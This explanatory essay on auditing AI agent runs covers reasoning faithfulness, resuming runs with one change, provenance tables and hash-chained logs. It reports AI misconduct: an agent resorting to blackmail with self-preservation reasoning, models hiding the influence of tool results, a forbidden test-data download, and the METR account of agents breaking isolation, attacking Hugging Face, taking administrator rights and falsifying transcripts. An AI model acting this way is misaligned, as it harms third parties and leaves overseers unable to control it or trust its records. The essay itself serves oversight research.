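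Coincidence may also explain some of the gap. An answer can match the user's preference by chance, and the reasoning would then have no decision to record. Gema and colleagues limited this by counting only cases in which the model took no firm side without the text. Still, if tool results influenced fewer answers, coincidences would make up more of the matches and the disclosure rate would fall. OLMo 3.1-32B, the model with the 77-point gap, followed the tool texts unusually rarely.

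Asking the model to attribute its information doesn't reliably fix the problem. Gema and colleagues added an instruction to name the source of all relevant information and explain how it shaped the answer. They compared how often models silently tailored answers to a preference found through a tool and to one in the user's message. With the instruction, the gap between the two narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For four of the seven, it narrowed mostly because the models left more out when the preference was in the user's message.

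*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to drawing strong conclusions from tests of this kind. It argues that a model doesn't compute in sentences, so any written account will omit something, and that an incomplete account isn't necessarily false. This seems right. An agent that gives "25% of memory" as its reason omits the documentation page, but it may still have applied the rule. Because of the hint experiments, an auditor can't safely conclude that a factor had no influence just because the reasoning doesn't mention it. The experiments provide much less evidence on whether the factors it does mention are the real ones.

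*Thought Branches* (2025) measures how much a sentence in a model's reasoning affects the outcome. It cuts the reasoning at that sentence, generates the rest many times, and compares the outcomes with and without the sentence. In one scenario, a model acting as an agent resorts to blackmail. Its reasoning contains sentences about preserving itself, which look like a motive, but these had little effect on whether it went on to blackmail anyone. In contrast, hints that the model didn't mention influenced its reasoning a little at a time, and the influence persisted even after the researchers removed the hint.

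### When the model has to write to succeed

The evaluation group METR argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that written reasoning can be useful even if it is an incomplete account. METR compares it to a scratchpad. If a model can't do a task without writing down the intermediate steps, a reader can find those steps in the text.

*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* tests this idea on a range of recent models by repeating an experiment that earlier researchers had run only on Google's Gemini. It uses simple hints, which a model can follow immediately, and complex hints, which it must first work out. Every model followed some simple hints without disclosing it. This raised the rate of hinted answers above the no-hint rate by amounts ranging from 3 percentage points for two open models to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the models gave the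 hinted answer at close to the no-hint rate, and when they did follow a hint, they reasoned about it openly.

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) give more direct evidence in *Computation, Not Memory*. They asked two small open models to move files to an archive without touching any locked ones. During the task, the agent learned from messages which file's lock had changed, but not whether the file was now locked. It had to work this out from the starting state and every change since. Without reasoning, the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, broke the rule in 22.8% of the attempts where it could have, compared with 1.4% to 2.3% when it reasoned before each command. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate fell from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%.

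The extra text could have helped only by giving the model more computation, so Mouseli and Moayedi replaced the reasoning with an equally long row of dots, which did not reproduce the benefit. They also swapped in reasoning written for a history in which one lock was different, and the agent acted on the swapped text even though its own history contradicted it. In this case, the written reasoning clearly helped produce the choice.

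Old reasoning can also influence an agent's choices, even when it is out of date. In one test, an earlier note correctly recorded that a file was unlocked, and a later message announced a change that locked it. When Qwen3-8B wrote no new reasoning, it moved the newly locked file in 31 of 75 cases with its notes in the context and in 10 of 75 without them. With the notes in the context, writing new reasoning reduced the number from 31 to 21. In a database run, a remark such as "memory use is fine", written before the agent raised `max_connections`, could have a similar effect.

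Written reasoning is better evidence of why an agent acted when the agent needed it to reach the decision. A model can calculate a quarter of 16 without writing anything down, so the agent's sentence about 25% could easily be there only for presentation. If the agent had instead calculated that 500 clients running three sorts each would need 6,000 MB on top of the 4 GB cache, and had then lowered `work_mem`, it would probably have needed the written steps. A long run is hard as a whole but consists largely of easy decisions like the first one.

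### Removing information from a solver tuner

You et al. tested what their tuner relies on by removing parts of its prompt. They ran each version once on each of 76 easy problems, with 30 proposals per run. A loss of 0.308 means that the solver needed about 31% of its usual time with the best configuration found.

| Version | What the researchers removed | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | Nothing | 0.308 |
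| No history | Results of earlier trials, the list of configurations already tried and the guide to reading the diagnostics | 0.342 |
| No diagnostics | The diagnosis of each solver run and the guide to reading it | 0.358 |
| No names | The names and default values of the settings, leaving numbers and permitted ranges | 0.523 |

Hiding the settings' names did by far the most damage, raising the loss to 70% above that of the full method. The tuner then performed about as well as conventional search methods, which reached losses between 0.490 and 0.519 after 50 proposals. It also got stuck more often. On 6 of the 76 problems it ran out of attempts to produce a valid new proposal, usually because it kept suggesting configurations it had already tried. Most of the model's advantage evidently comes from knowing something about the settings, and it can't apply that knowledge when a label like "setting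 5" replaces the name.

The other two removals raised the loss by 11% and 16%. With one run per problem, the difference is too small to say much about whether history or diagnostics matter more. Each removal took out several things at once. The version without names also lacked the default values, which may explain part of its poor result.

You and colleagues attribute the method's success to combining knowledge of the settings with the diagnostics, but their results support a weaker claim. Given the settings' names but no diagnostics, the tuner still cut solving time to about 36% of the default, most of the full improvement. To show that the combination adds something beyond its parts, they would also have needed to test a version with neither the names nor the diagnostics.

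These are averages over many decisions, so they don't reveal the cause of any single edit. In one response that You and colleagues reproduce, the model cut back strong branching, a slow procedure in which the solver tries several ways of splitting a problem before choosing one. The model's stated reason was that strong branching had taken 16 of 28 seconds. That may be the true cause, but the model could have suggested the same edit without the timing, since the settings' names indicate which ones control strong branching. Changing the 16 seconds to 1 in the saved prompt and collecting new proposals would test this.

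### False reasons that may still be the cause

*Beyond the Black Box* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes another solver-tuning agent, whose reasons are easier to check. The agent had to state a hypothesis with each change and predict how the next solver log would differ. In most sessions, it also had to record whether the prediction came true. Of 2,505 predictions with a clear verdict, the agent marked 1,582, or 63%, as refuted, which would be unlikely if it wrote verdicts only to make its choices look good.

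Experts checked 60 of these verdicts and their explanations against the logs. They judged 45 supported and 9 contradicted, and found too little evidence for the other 6. In one contradicted case, the agent had predicted that each search step would take less time, and it marked this as confirmed because the solver finished sooner. In fact the time per step had more than doubled, from 0.338 to 0.784 milliseconds, and the solver finished sooner because it took fewer steps.

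The experts checked whether an explanation was true of the solver, not whether it caused the agent's choice. For instance, a pilot version of the agent proposed adding more cuts, which are extra constraints that help the solver prove how good a solution can be. The agent argued that this proof was lagging, but the log showed that the solver had proved the correct limit after one second and was only slow to find a good solution. The agent's stated reason was false, but it may well have been the real reason for the proposal. The agent could also make a true statement about the solver after deciding on other grounds.

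Luo and colleagues also describe a run in which the agent separated causes by experiment. It first switched to another method for solving the subproblems, hoping to reduce the computation in each search step, and the log showed that it had. It then turned on aggressive cuts throughout the search, and the time fell to 484.5 seconds. That setting controls cuts both at the start of the search and later, so the agent tested each separately. The solver took 568.0 seconds with only the early cuts and 60.5 seconds with only the later ones. The agent then undid its first change, and the solver took 60.8 seconds, with the same search path in the log. The first change therefore no longer mattered, but a reader who stopped at the log entry showing that it had worked as predicted would have credited it with the result.

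### Resuming a run with one thing changed

To test a cause, the researchers usually go back to a saved point in a run, change one thing and let the model continue. They need the exact request from that point. They also need to choose the right point and the right change, and tools for reading transcripts can help with that.

Docent, a tool built by the research organisation Transluce, uses language models to search, summarise and group long agent transcripts. On the InterCode benchmark, it found runs in which agents had tried to use software packages that weren't installed. Adding the packages raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%. The search had produced a hypothesis about why runs failed, and adding the packages tested it. Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, part of Docent's documentation, likewise says that asking a model to compare two agents is useful for proposing hypotheses but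 not for validating them. A language model asked how two transcripts differ is likely to report a difference whether or not a real one exists.

In the documentation for its testing tool, the security company Dreadnode describes several ways to resume a run. The simplest resends a saved request to see whether the model responds the same way. Another edits a message or a tool result first. In both cases the model produces only its next response, and no tools run. A third lets the agent continue from the chosen point with working tools and a restored copy of the files.

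The next few responses may be enough for the 64 GB test. If the agent continues with working tools, it may check the memory again and find the real 16 GB, so a longer test needs either a server with 64 GB or a tool that keeps reporting 64 GB. Restoring the files doesn't restore the state of a running database server, which has to be reset separately.

The experimenter needs several runs because the model may respond differently each time. If it sets 16 GB in 60% of the edited runs, chance largely determines whether a single run supports the rule or the memorised value. If 18 of 30 runs set 16 GB, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 42% to 75%. If none of 30 runs sets 4 GB, the true rate for that value could still be nearly 10%. The experimenter also needs several runs of the unchanged request, because the agent may not always choose 4 GB there.

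Karvonen, Ong and colleagues automated this kind of experiment in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026). Their system collects 30 responses to a prompt and looks for unexpected behaviour. It then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each case, editing the prompt each time and measuring how often the behaviour occurs. In one case, Google's open model Gemma kept making the same coding error. The proposed explanation was that the names of a function's inputs had misled it. If so, renaming them should make the error disappear. The researchers treat the measured results as facts but not the explanations, because a language model wrote those and may have left out something important.

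An experiment of this kind doesn't need a stated reason. The PostgreSQL agent never explained why it chose 500 connections, but the documentation page in its context warned about memory use with many sessions. An experimenter could delete the warning from the saved request and collect 30 new responses. If the agent chose 500 as often as before, the warning had no large effect on the choice. If it now chose higher numbers, the warning had been lowering its choice, even though the agent never mentioned the warning.

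### Reading the model's internal activity

Some researchers look for causes inside the model. As a model processes text, it produces large sets of numbers called activations. Some tools describe these in words, and others break them into recurring patterns that people can label. Such a tool might detect that the warning about many sessions was represented in the activations when the model chose 500 connections, even though none of its responses mentions the warning.

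Karvonen and colleagues tested whether three of these tools help predict the results of their experiments. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some versions, Claude could also use one of the tools up to five times. None of the three tools led to better predictions than the transcript alone, and this held for two studied models and for predictors from three model families. The tools' output usually included descriptions of both the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, but almost never a statement that one had caused the other.

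Most of the behaviours in this test were simple, and the tools may do better on more elaborate ones such as deception. Karvonen and colleagues still find the tools valuable as evidence of what a model represents internally, but advise treating causal claims based on them as only suggestive. Customers of a hosted model can't use the tools because they don't have access to the activations, but they can still edit the prompt and sample new responses.

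## Tying a finding to the record that supports it

An experimenter can resume a run from a saved request, but an auditor often has only the records of a finished run. A finding about that run is auditable if someone who took no part in it can check the finding against those records. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies the term to the whole agent, requiring that authorised parties be able to reconstruct and verify its decisions and actions. Judging one finding at a time is more practical, because the same log can be enough to check that the agent wrote `shared_buffers = 4GB` but useless for checking where the 4 GB came from.

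A complete log doesn't make every finding auditable. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026), which describes a tool for reviewing agents' work, points out that reviewers usually start from a conclusion and work backwards to the file that contains the evidence, the action that produced the file, and any check on the result. A chronological log may contain all of these, but the reviewer still has to work out which ones belong together.

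### Supported findings and correct guesses

Suppose the scaffold in the PostgreSQL run had given each tool result a short label and asked the agent to list the labels it relied on before each edit. Before setting `shared_buffers` to 4 GB, the agent lists only `in-2`. The 4 GB depends on two results: the documentation page, which recommends 25% of memory, and the output showing how much memory the machine has. An auditor who has the tool results but not the key to the labels can't tell which of the two `in-2` refers to, and so would have no basis for reporting that the agent cited the documentation page.

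The auditor's finding is true if `in-2` was the page, but it is supported only if the auditor's records are enough to establish that. A true but unsupported finding is a correct guess, and someone with only the same records can't tell it from a wrong one. The right answer here is that the records don't establish which result the agent cited, and anyone who scores auditors should count this justified abstention as correct. Abstaining when the key is available is a mistake, so an auditor can't score well by always abstaining.

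### A banking study with a missing table

*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how often model readers guess in this situation. The researchers used saved runs in which agents had carried out tasks, such as paying a bill, in a simulated bank. Before each tool call, the scaffold had prompted the agent for a short explanation and a "Basis", a list of identifiers for the inputs it relied on. The researchers applied a fixed rule to 96 runs to pick one action and one value from each, such as the account number in a transfer. Nothing fitted the rule in 32 runs, which left 64 cases.

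Two model readers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna, answered three questions about each case:

1. Does the value occur in the user's own request?
2. Which earlier records from outside the conversation, such as tool results, contain it?
3. Which of those records did the agent cite in its Basis?

The readers received an evidence packet with the tool log and the agent's explanation and Basis. One version also included a table of bindings, which linked each identifier to the record it named. A program worked out the reference answers from the complete records, which the readers never received.

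In one case, the agent read a bill that included the payee's account number, and the scaffold stored the text as `act-01.result`. The agent then sent money to that account and gave `in-3` as its Basis. The packet left out the user's request, so the right response to the first question was to abstain. The answer to the second was `act-01.result`. The bank's confirmation also included the number, but it came after the transfer and so couldn't have been the source. The answer to the third depended on whether the table had a row linking `in-3` to `act-01.result`. With that row, the packet was enough to show that the agent had cited the bill. Without it, `in-3` could have named another input, so a reader should have abstained. Sonnet answered `act-01.result` both times, although without the table this was only a correct guess.

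The third question could be settled without the table in 36 of the 64 cases. In 18 of them the agent had recorded no Basis, and in the other 18 the answer was "none" whatever the identifiers meant. The results for the 28 cases that needed the table were:

| Reader | Table supplied | Justified abstentions | Supported answers | Unsupported assertions | Unsupported but matching the full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
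| Sonnet | No | 2 | 0 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet | Yes | 0 | 24 | 4 | 0 |
| Luna | No | 7 | 0 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna | Yes | 0 | 21 | 5 | 0 |

Luna's two remaining answers with the table were wrong in other ways. Sonnet could read the log, since it answered the second question correctly in all 64 cases without the table. Sonnet probably treated whichever record contained the value as the one the agent had cited.

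Scoring the answers only against the full record would have hidden most of this improvement. Across all 64 cases, the number of Sonnet's answers to the third question that the evidence justified, including abstentions, rose from 26 without the table to 49 with it. The number that matched the full record rose only from 46 to 49. For Luna, justified answers rose from 38 to 49 and matches from 43 to 49.

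One reader's unsupported guesses were right 22 times out of 26, so an investigator could reasonably report one as a probable inference, but not as a finding. The researchers could calculate that rate only because they had the table. Luna's guesses in the same 28 cases were right only 12 times out of 21, and an auditor without the table can't know which rate applies. Agreement between readers doesn't supply the missing evidence either, since in 11 cases both gave the same correct answer without support for it.

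Readers can also guess more when they have part of a record than when they have none of it. In an earlier comparison on the same cases, neither reader made unsupported assertions about citations when it had only the tool log. When the researchers added the agent's explanation and Basis, but not the table, Luna made 27 and Sonnet 28. The researchers also replaced the identifiers with meaningless strings, in case the identifiers themselves were prompting guesses. In the 28 cases that needed the table, this reduced Luna's unsupported assertions from 21 to 14 but left Sonnet's at 26.

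A simple program made no errors. It searched the packet for the exact value, looked up the cited identifiers in the table, and kept the records found in both steps. Without the table, it abstained in the 28 cases that needed it. Its perfect score is unsurprising because the researchers had defined the right answers by the same search and lookup. But even with the table, each reader gave an unjustified answer in 15 of the 64 cases, so it makes little sense to use a model for questions of this kind.

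The study covers 13 tasks in one simulated bank, with one response from each reader per condition, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation between responses. With tasks weighted equally, the 95% interval for the table's effect on justified answers runs from 15 to 51 percentage points for Sonnet, but from 0.3 to 30 for Luna. Both readers ran with reasoning turned off, and models that reason first might abstain more often. The table was removed deliberately, so the results don't indicate how often real logs lack one. The table is needed whatever these figures are, because a label can't identify a record without something that links the two.

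### What a configuration log has to link

For the PostgreSQL run, a full chain from the setting to its source might look like this:

```
setting       shared_buffers = 4GB in postgresql.conf
written by    run pg-0317, call 7, edit_file, call_07a
agent cited   in-2
in-2 names    result of call 5, read_page
page          Resource Consumption, version 18, SHA-256 c07e...
passage       characters 2210 to 2385
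rule taken    25% of memory
```

The run number matters because `in-2` will probably name something else in the next run. The version matters because documentation changes, so an auditor who opens today's page may find different advice from what the agent received. Lin and colleagues note that documentation also lags behind the software. The chain also needs a second branch, to the command that printed 16 GB, because the rule doesn't give 4 GB without that figure.

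In *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, Yin, Du and colleagues (2026) propose records like these for agents that do research. Each binding identifies the claim, the evidence, the place in the evidence, the value or rule taken from it, and the role it plays. In their example, an agent writes that a method improves accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, but the experiment log contains a smaller gain. A checking program follows the binding, compares the two numbers and marks the claim as unsupported. A reviewer can then find the error without reading every model call. The researchers have not yet tested whether this saves reviewers time.

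A citation and a log need an explicit link to the claim they support. In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) moved claims to records where they didn't belong, leaving each citation and each log valid on its own. A checker that used the citation and the log separately caught 18% of these swaps, and adding a shared run number raised this to 23%. The checker caught 99% when each record also tied the claim to its exact place in the agent's output, the passage it cited and the steps that led to it.

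An intact link doesn't guarantee that the passage supports the claim. Hu and colleagues tested a simple rule that accepts a claim if it shares enough words with the passage, and the rule accepted all 16 claims they had designed to fool it. In the PostgreSQL documentation, the sentence advising against using more than 40% of memory shares many words with a claim that 40% is a good value, but doesn't support it.

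Some tuners add steps between the passage and the setting. *L2T-Tune* (2025) describes an earlier database tuner, DB-BERT, which turns passages from manuals and forums into rules, such as setting a value to a share of memory. DB-BERT then multiplies the value by a factor between 0.25 and 4 and weighs hints against one another. On a 16 GB server, a rule of 25% of memory gives 4 GB, and a factor of 0.5 reduces this to 2 GB. An auditor with only the passage and the final value would think the tuner had ignored the advice.

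A benchmark score has to be linked to the configuration in effect when the benchmark ran. Suppose the PostgreSQL agent had run its benchmark after reloading the file but before restarting the server. The file would have contained 4 GB while the server was still using 128 MB, so anyone who matched the score to the file would attribute it to the wrong value. The solver tuner of You and colleagues has a similar problem. It keeps the full configuration of every trial, but its prompts give an earlier trial's configuration only as a list of differences from the best one so far. If trial 8 becomes the new best, trial 3's list may grow from one difference to four even though its configuration hasn't changed. To interpret the list, an auditor needs to know which configuration was the best when the scaffold built that prompt.

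Three questions about the PostgreSQL run need quite different records:

| Audit question | Records needed | If one is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Which document did the agent cite for the 4 GB? | The edit, the cited label, the run's table of labels, and the page's text and version | Without the table, the auditor has to abstain |
| Which configuration produced this benchmark score? | The benchmark's output and start time, the times of restarts, and a snapshot of the settings in force | Without the snapshot, the auditor can vouch only for settings that a tool printed |
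| Had the model received the error message when it changed the value? | The failed command's output, the exact request before the edit, and the edit | Without the request, the scaffold may have cut the message out |

Yin and colleagues suggest using such questions as an acceptance test for a logging system. If a program can't answer them from the log, the work isn't auditable in their sense, even if the log records every prompt and tool call.

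Even a complete chain establishes only what the agent named, and finding out what moved it takes an experiment.

### Links that a model adds afterwards

A scaffold can record some links as they arise, such as the one between a tool call and its result. Other links require interpretation. Kim and colleagues' tool builds a graph of a session with links such as "uses", "produces", "checked_by" and "supports". A program extracts the messages, tool calls and results from the transcript, but a language model groups them and draws the links. A "supports" link is therefore the language model's interpretation, and someone has to check it like any other finding. Kim and colleagues keep the underlying records one click away so that people can do this. They demonstrate the tool on two sessions but don't measure how often its links are right.

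Model readers seem to be poor judges of their own evidence. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, gave three model readers records of coding agents' runs and asked what fault the agent had worked on and which passages supported the answer. The readers named the fault correctly in 91%, 74% and 81% of runs. A program then identified the source of each quoted passage. Only 69%, 41% and 48% of the quotations came from sources such as tool output rather than the agent's own words. The readers overestimated this share by 18, 55 and 46 percentage points. Between 4% and 15% of the quoted passages weren't in the records.

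A model's claim that tool output confirms its finding is weak evidence by itself. It is better to have the model quote the passage, then use a program to find the quote in the transcript and identify its author. Neither step protects against a false or incomplete record.

### The same files with and without their organisation

Links also affect how much an auditor can find in a limited time. *Reliable Before Profitable* (Mao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested this with QuantHarness, a scaffold in which agents turn a written request into a stock-trading strategy and test it on past prices. GPT-5.5 audited 44 run records, covering 30 tasks, in three forms each. The organised form had descriptive file names, links between related files and an index by type of evidence. The unorganised form had the same files, numbered instead of named, without the links or the index. The third form had only the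 final strategy and summary files.

The auditor had to find 12 or 13 pieces of evidence per record, such as the validation report and the exact code that a model reviewer had approved. A piece counted only if the auditor returned its correct location and the matching hash. A program then tried to replay each run from the files the auditor had found. It repeated the validation and the price test, reused the model reviewer's saved proposal, and checked whether the strategy was accepted or blocked as before.

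| Form of the record | Evidence found | Runs replayed |
|---|---|---|
| Organised | 100.0% | 44 of 44 |
| Same files, unorganised | 43.2% | 0 of 44 |
| Final files only | 27.6% | 0 of 44 |

The gap between the first two rows is large, but the test favoured the organised form. The auditor had 12 tool calls per record, and only the organised form let it look up several pieces of evidence in one call. A replay needed about nine files on top of the 12 or 13, so an auditor that had to search for each one separately would have run out of calls. The unorganised record still contained everything, and the auditor might have found it all with 100 calls. The experiment therefore shows that organisation together with a good lookup tool lets an auditor find evidence in far fewer calls, but it can't separate the effect of the links from that of the lookup tool. In the third row, the intermediate files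 were missing from the record, so more calls wouldn't have helped.

For a configuration run, an index might list each changed setting with the call that changed it, the evidence the agent cited and the next benchmark. A program could build most of the index during the run with little overhead.

### DiscoveryAgent's audit experiments

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă et al., 2026) describes a research system that saves its state after every query and keeps every version of its code. Separate audit agents can search these records. To test how well the auditors catch false claims, the researchers took 50 claims from the final report of each of three systems (DiscoveryAgent, a research system called Kosmos and a general coding agent) that had worked on classifying variable stars. They made 25 of each 50 claims false, for example by inflating a number or deleting a caveat, and repeated this with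 five different selections. An auditor with access to the system's records then labelled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain.

With the strongest auditor model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the F1 score on DiscoveryAgent's records was 0.965 out of 1. Scores on the other two systems' records were lower, and the errors the auditor missed help explain why. Kosmos's report gave the share of stars with data in one colour band as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only 3 of 6 audits caught this, because the correct figure was not in the data summary but in another file that the summary referred to. The researchers had also deleted a warning from the coding agent's report that the agent had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three audits missed this because the evidence was spread across separate experiments. In another case, summaries mixed scores from different versions of a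 model. A tuning log might mix benchmark results from different configurations in the same way.

When the auditor had the reports but no records, its scores fell to 0.268, 0.135 and 0.315, which confirms that it had been using the records rather than spotting implausible claims. But only "misrepresented" counted as catching a false claim, so an auditor that answered "uncertain" to everything would have scored zero, even though "uncertain" is often the justified answer without records. Labelling all 50 claims "misrepresented" would have scored 0.667, so the low scores probably reflect caution as well as failure.

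Queen and colleagues also gave eight people a research paper with 36 inserted errors and an hour to find them. Four had the paper and the code. The other four also had the saved records and an audit agent, and found an average of 3.5 errors each, only about a tenth of the total, compared with 0.25 in the first group. That 14-to-1 ratio depends on the single error that the first group found. The first group also wasn't allowed to use any AI tools, so the difference could come from having an AI assistant rather than from the records. A third group with the code and an assistant but no records would have separated the two effects.

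Such records also made it possible to trace and fix a problem that nobody had planted. In one of DiscoveryAgent's own runs, on predicting the effects of protein mutations, an audit agent traced some stored predictions to a forbidden download of test data and identified the round in which it happened. The researchers went back to the state saved at the end of round 5, blocked the source and resumed from round 6.

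## Missing and altered records

An auditor who has traced a finding to the right record still has to decide whether to trust that record. A log is complete if it contains every event it should cover. It has integrity if nobody has changed it since the scaffold wrote it. A record is accurate at writing if it was true when the scaffold wrote it.

A log can fail on any one of these and pass on the others. If the PostgreSQL agent runs a script that also raises `work_mem`, but the scaffold records only the two edits the agent made directly, the log is incomplete. If an administrator later changes the recorded 500 connections to 300, the log loses its integrity. If the scaffold writes "server restarted" because the restart command gave no error, but the old server process is still running, the record is false from the start.

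Financial auditors make similar distinctions. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) borrows two of their terms, completeness and occurrence. Occurrence means that the recorded events happened. Accuracy is a stricter test, since a record that gives the wrong time for a real restart meets the occurrence test but is inaccurate.

### A hash chain with three records

The usual way to protect a log is a hash chain. Each record gets a hash computed from its own text and the hash of the record before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what agents may do, adds a sequence number to each record and includes it in the hash. For three records from the PostgreSQL run, the chain might look like this, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

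```
no.  record                        previous hash  own hash
1    set shared_buffers to 4GB     0000           a41f
2    set max_connections to 500    a41f           7c09
3    restart the server            7c09           e2b6
```

Record 1 has no predecessor, so its hash is computed from a fixed starting value and its own text. The hash of record 2 is computed from record 1's hash, `a41f`, and the text about 500 connections. The hash of record 3 is computed from record 2's hash, `7c09`, and the text about the restart. The last hash, `e2b6`, therefore depends on all three records.

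Now somebody changes 500 to 300. A program that recomputes the hash of record 2 gets `15d8` instead of the stored `7c09` and reports the change. The editor can replace `7c09` with `15d8`, but record 3 still contains `7c09` as its previous hash. To hide the edit, the editor has to recompute everything from record 2 onwards:

```
no.  record                        previous hash  own hash
1    set shared_buffers to 4GB     0000           a41f
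2    set max_connections to 300    a41f           15d8
3    restart the server            15d8           93aa
```

This chain is consistent, and a checker who has only the chain would accept it. But its last hash is now `93aa`. If the operator sent the original last hash, `e2b6`, to another organisation at the end of the run, anyone who compares the two will find the mismatch. The editor can't avoid this by adjusting the text until the chain ends in `e2b6` again, because with full-length hashes the search would take far too long.

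Deleting records from the end is easier than changing them. If record 3 is deleted, the first two still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for agents that design genomes, therefore recommends keeping the last hash and the number of records outside the log. That copy also has to be recent. If the operator updates it once an hour, someone who controls the log can rewrite any record added since the last update without being caught.

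The method is much older than language models. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for sealing the records of agent runs, traces it to Haber and Stornetta, who linked hashes in order to time-stamp documents. Schneier and Kelsey later adapted it so that an intruder who takes over a computer can't secretly alter entries made before the break-in.

### What a hash chain can't reveal

If the scaffold never recorded the script that raised `work_mem`, the chain still runs from 1 to 3 without a gap. The false "server restarted" gets a valid hash like any other text. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes another system of this kind, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. The system protects the events that reach the recorder but does not guarantee that all events reach it.

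Dai and colleagues tested this on aider, a coding agent. They added a hash chain to its log and then made the scaffold write false records. In 14 runs the scaffold left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

They also found records that were incomplete though no one had tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used scaffold, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sends several in one reply, the scaffold rejects the reply and prompts the model again, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. With one model, the saved records of 19 out of 28 runs lacked tool calls but looked complete.

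Careful reading is a poor substitute for a check. The researchers changed one passage in each of 115 records and asked readers whether a record had been altered. The best model reader said yes for 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. For a panel of people, the figures were 37% and 10%. If one record in ten had been altered, nearly half of the records the best reader flagged would be originals, and it would miss about half of the altered ones.

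### The Hugging Face investigation

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a real case in which investigators had to judge all three properties. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These agents weren't configuring systems, but the records of agents that do would have the same problems.

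Two people from METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, which included the models' raw reasoning, and a copy of the main message board with more than 70,000 messages and files.

To estimate how complete the transcripts were, METR picked 100 messages at random from the board and had a model search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. The model found the action for 93 messages. For six more, it found an agent that had probably written the message but not the action itself, mostly because the transcript ended too early or a reset of the agent's workspace had erased part of it. It found no author for the last message. METR concludes that the transcripts capture a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. The 95% interval is about 86% to 97%. This is consistent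 with a separate estimate that resets had erased 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the board.

The same test had exposed a much worse gap earlier. On the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Tracing messages showed that this set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. The selection also made the set a poor basis for estimating what share of the agents had joined the attack, even if each transcript was a perfect record. For the third visit, OpenAI used a much more neutral rule, searching for every transcript from the test that mentioned the board's address.

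The 90% figure applies only to the main board. Agents also exchanged messages elsewhere, but METR believes these were a small minority of the communication.

The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, only approximate times for the start and end of each run. The investigators looked for places where a tool's output included the current time, and estimated the times in between from the number of messages. For example, if the output showed 10:00 at message 400 and 10:50 at message 500, they would estimate 10:20 for message 440. They checked the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from their neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes.

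This makes the method look more accurate than it is, because known times tend to cluster and the test mostly covered places near another known time. Near the start or end of a transcript, an estimate could be off by hours. The estimates are accurate enough to establish that the attack followed days of other activity, but often not to establish which of two agents acted first. In a tuning run, such errors could lead a reader to attribute a benchmark score to the wrong configuration.

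The investigators couldn't read more than a thousand transcripts by hand in six days, so they used language models to read most of them, at a cost of roughly $400,000. They mainly spot-checked the results rather than fully validating them against human labels. One model left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The models also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent in the transcript. One summarised an agent's malicious change to a Hugging Face project without making clear that the agent had described the change deceptively.

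The readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found no case of a reader lying but isn't confident that it would have noticed one.

The agents had also falsified some of the records in over 7% of the transcripts. The investigators found only small, obvious cases, but they can't rule out subtler ones.

### What the investigators could still conclude

An investigator needs only trustworthy records of an event to establish that it happened, but needs a complete log to establish that it never did. Zhao builds this difference into a rule for auditing claims such as "a person approves every external email". One email sent without approval contradicts the claim even if many other records are missing, provided the log of approvals is complete for the period in question. To support the claim, an auditor needs evidence that the records include every email and that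 each one was approved.

METR's main findings are that hundreds of agents communicated, divided up work and attacked Hugging Face. The remaining records are enough to show that these events happened, even with a tenth of the activity missing. The findings don't depend on any single record, because the investigators could often match a message on the board to the action that wrote it and to other agents' reactions. The number of agents in the attack is less certain because it came from a model reader's labels, but it would still be in the hundreds even if the error were large.

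The negative findings are weaker. The investigators saw no agent succeed in editing its transcript afterwards, and found only a few mild attempts to deceive people. If a random 10% of the activity is missing, the transcripts have a 10% chance of omitting something that happened once and a 0.1% chance of omitting every instance of something that happened three times. If readers also catch only half of the recorded cases, the chance that they find none rises to 55% for something that happened once and 17% for something that happened three times. The real losses weren't random, though. A reset erases a whole stretch of one agent's work, so three events close together could disappear at once.

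METR repeatedly writes that it can't rule out rare or well-hidden cases. It also had to trust OpenAI to some extent, because the investigators could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI itself attested that the transcripts were unredacted.

### A record the agent can't write to

Some agents in the incident edited logs they could reach. This did not affect the transcripts, which came from a separate mechanism. The message board was more exposed because, by 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights on the system that stored it. OpenAI copied the board the next day. METR thinks it unlikely that agents had materially altered it but can't rule this out.

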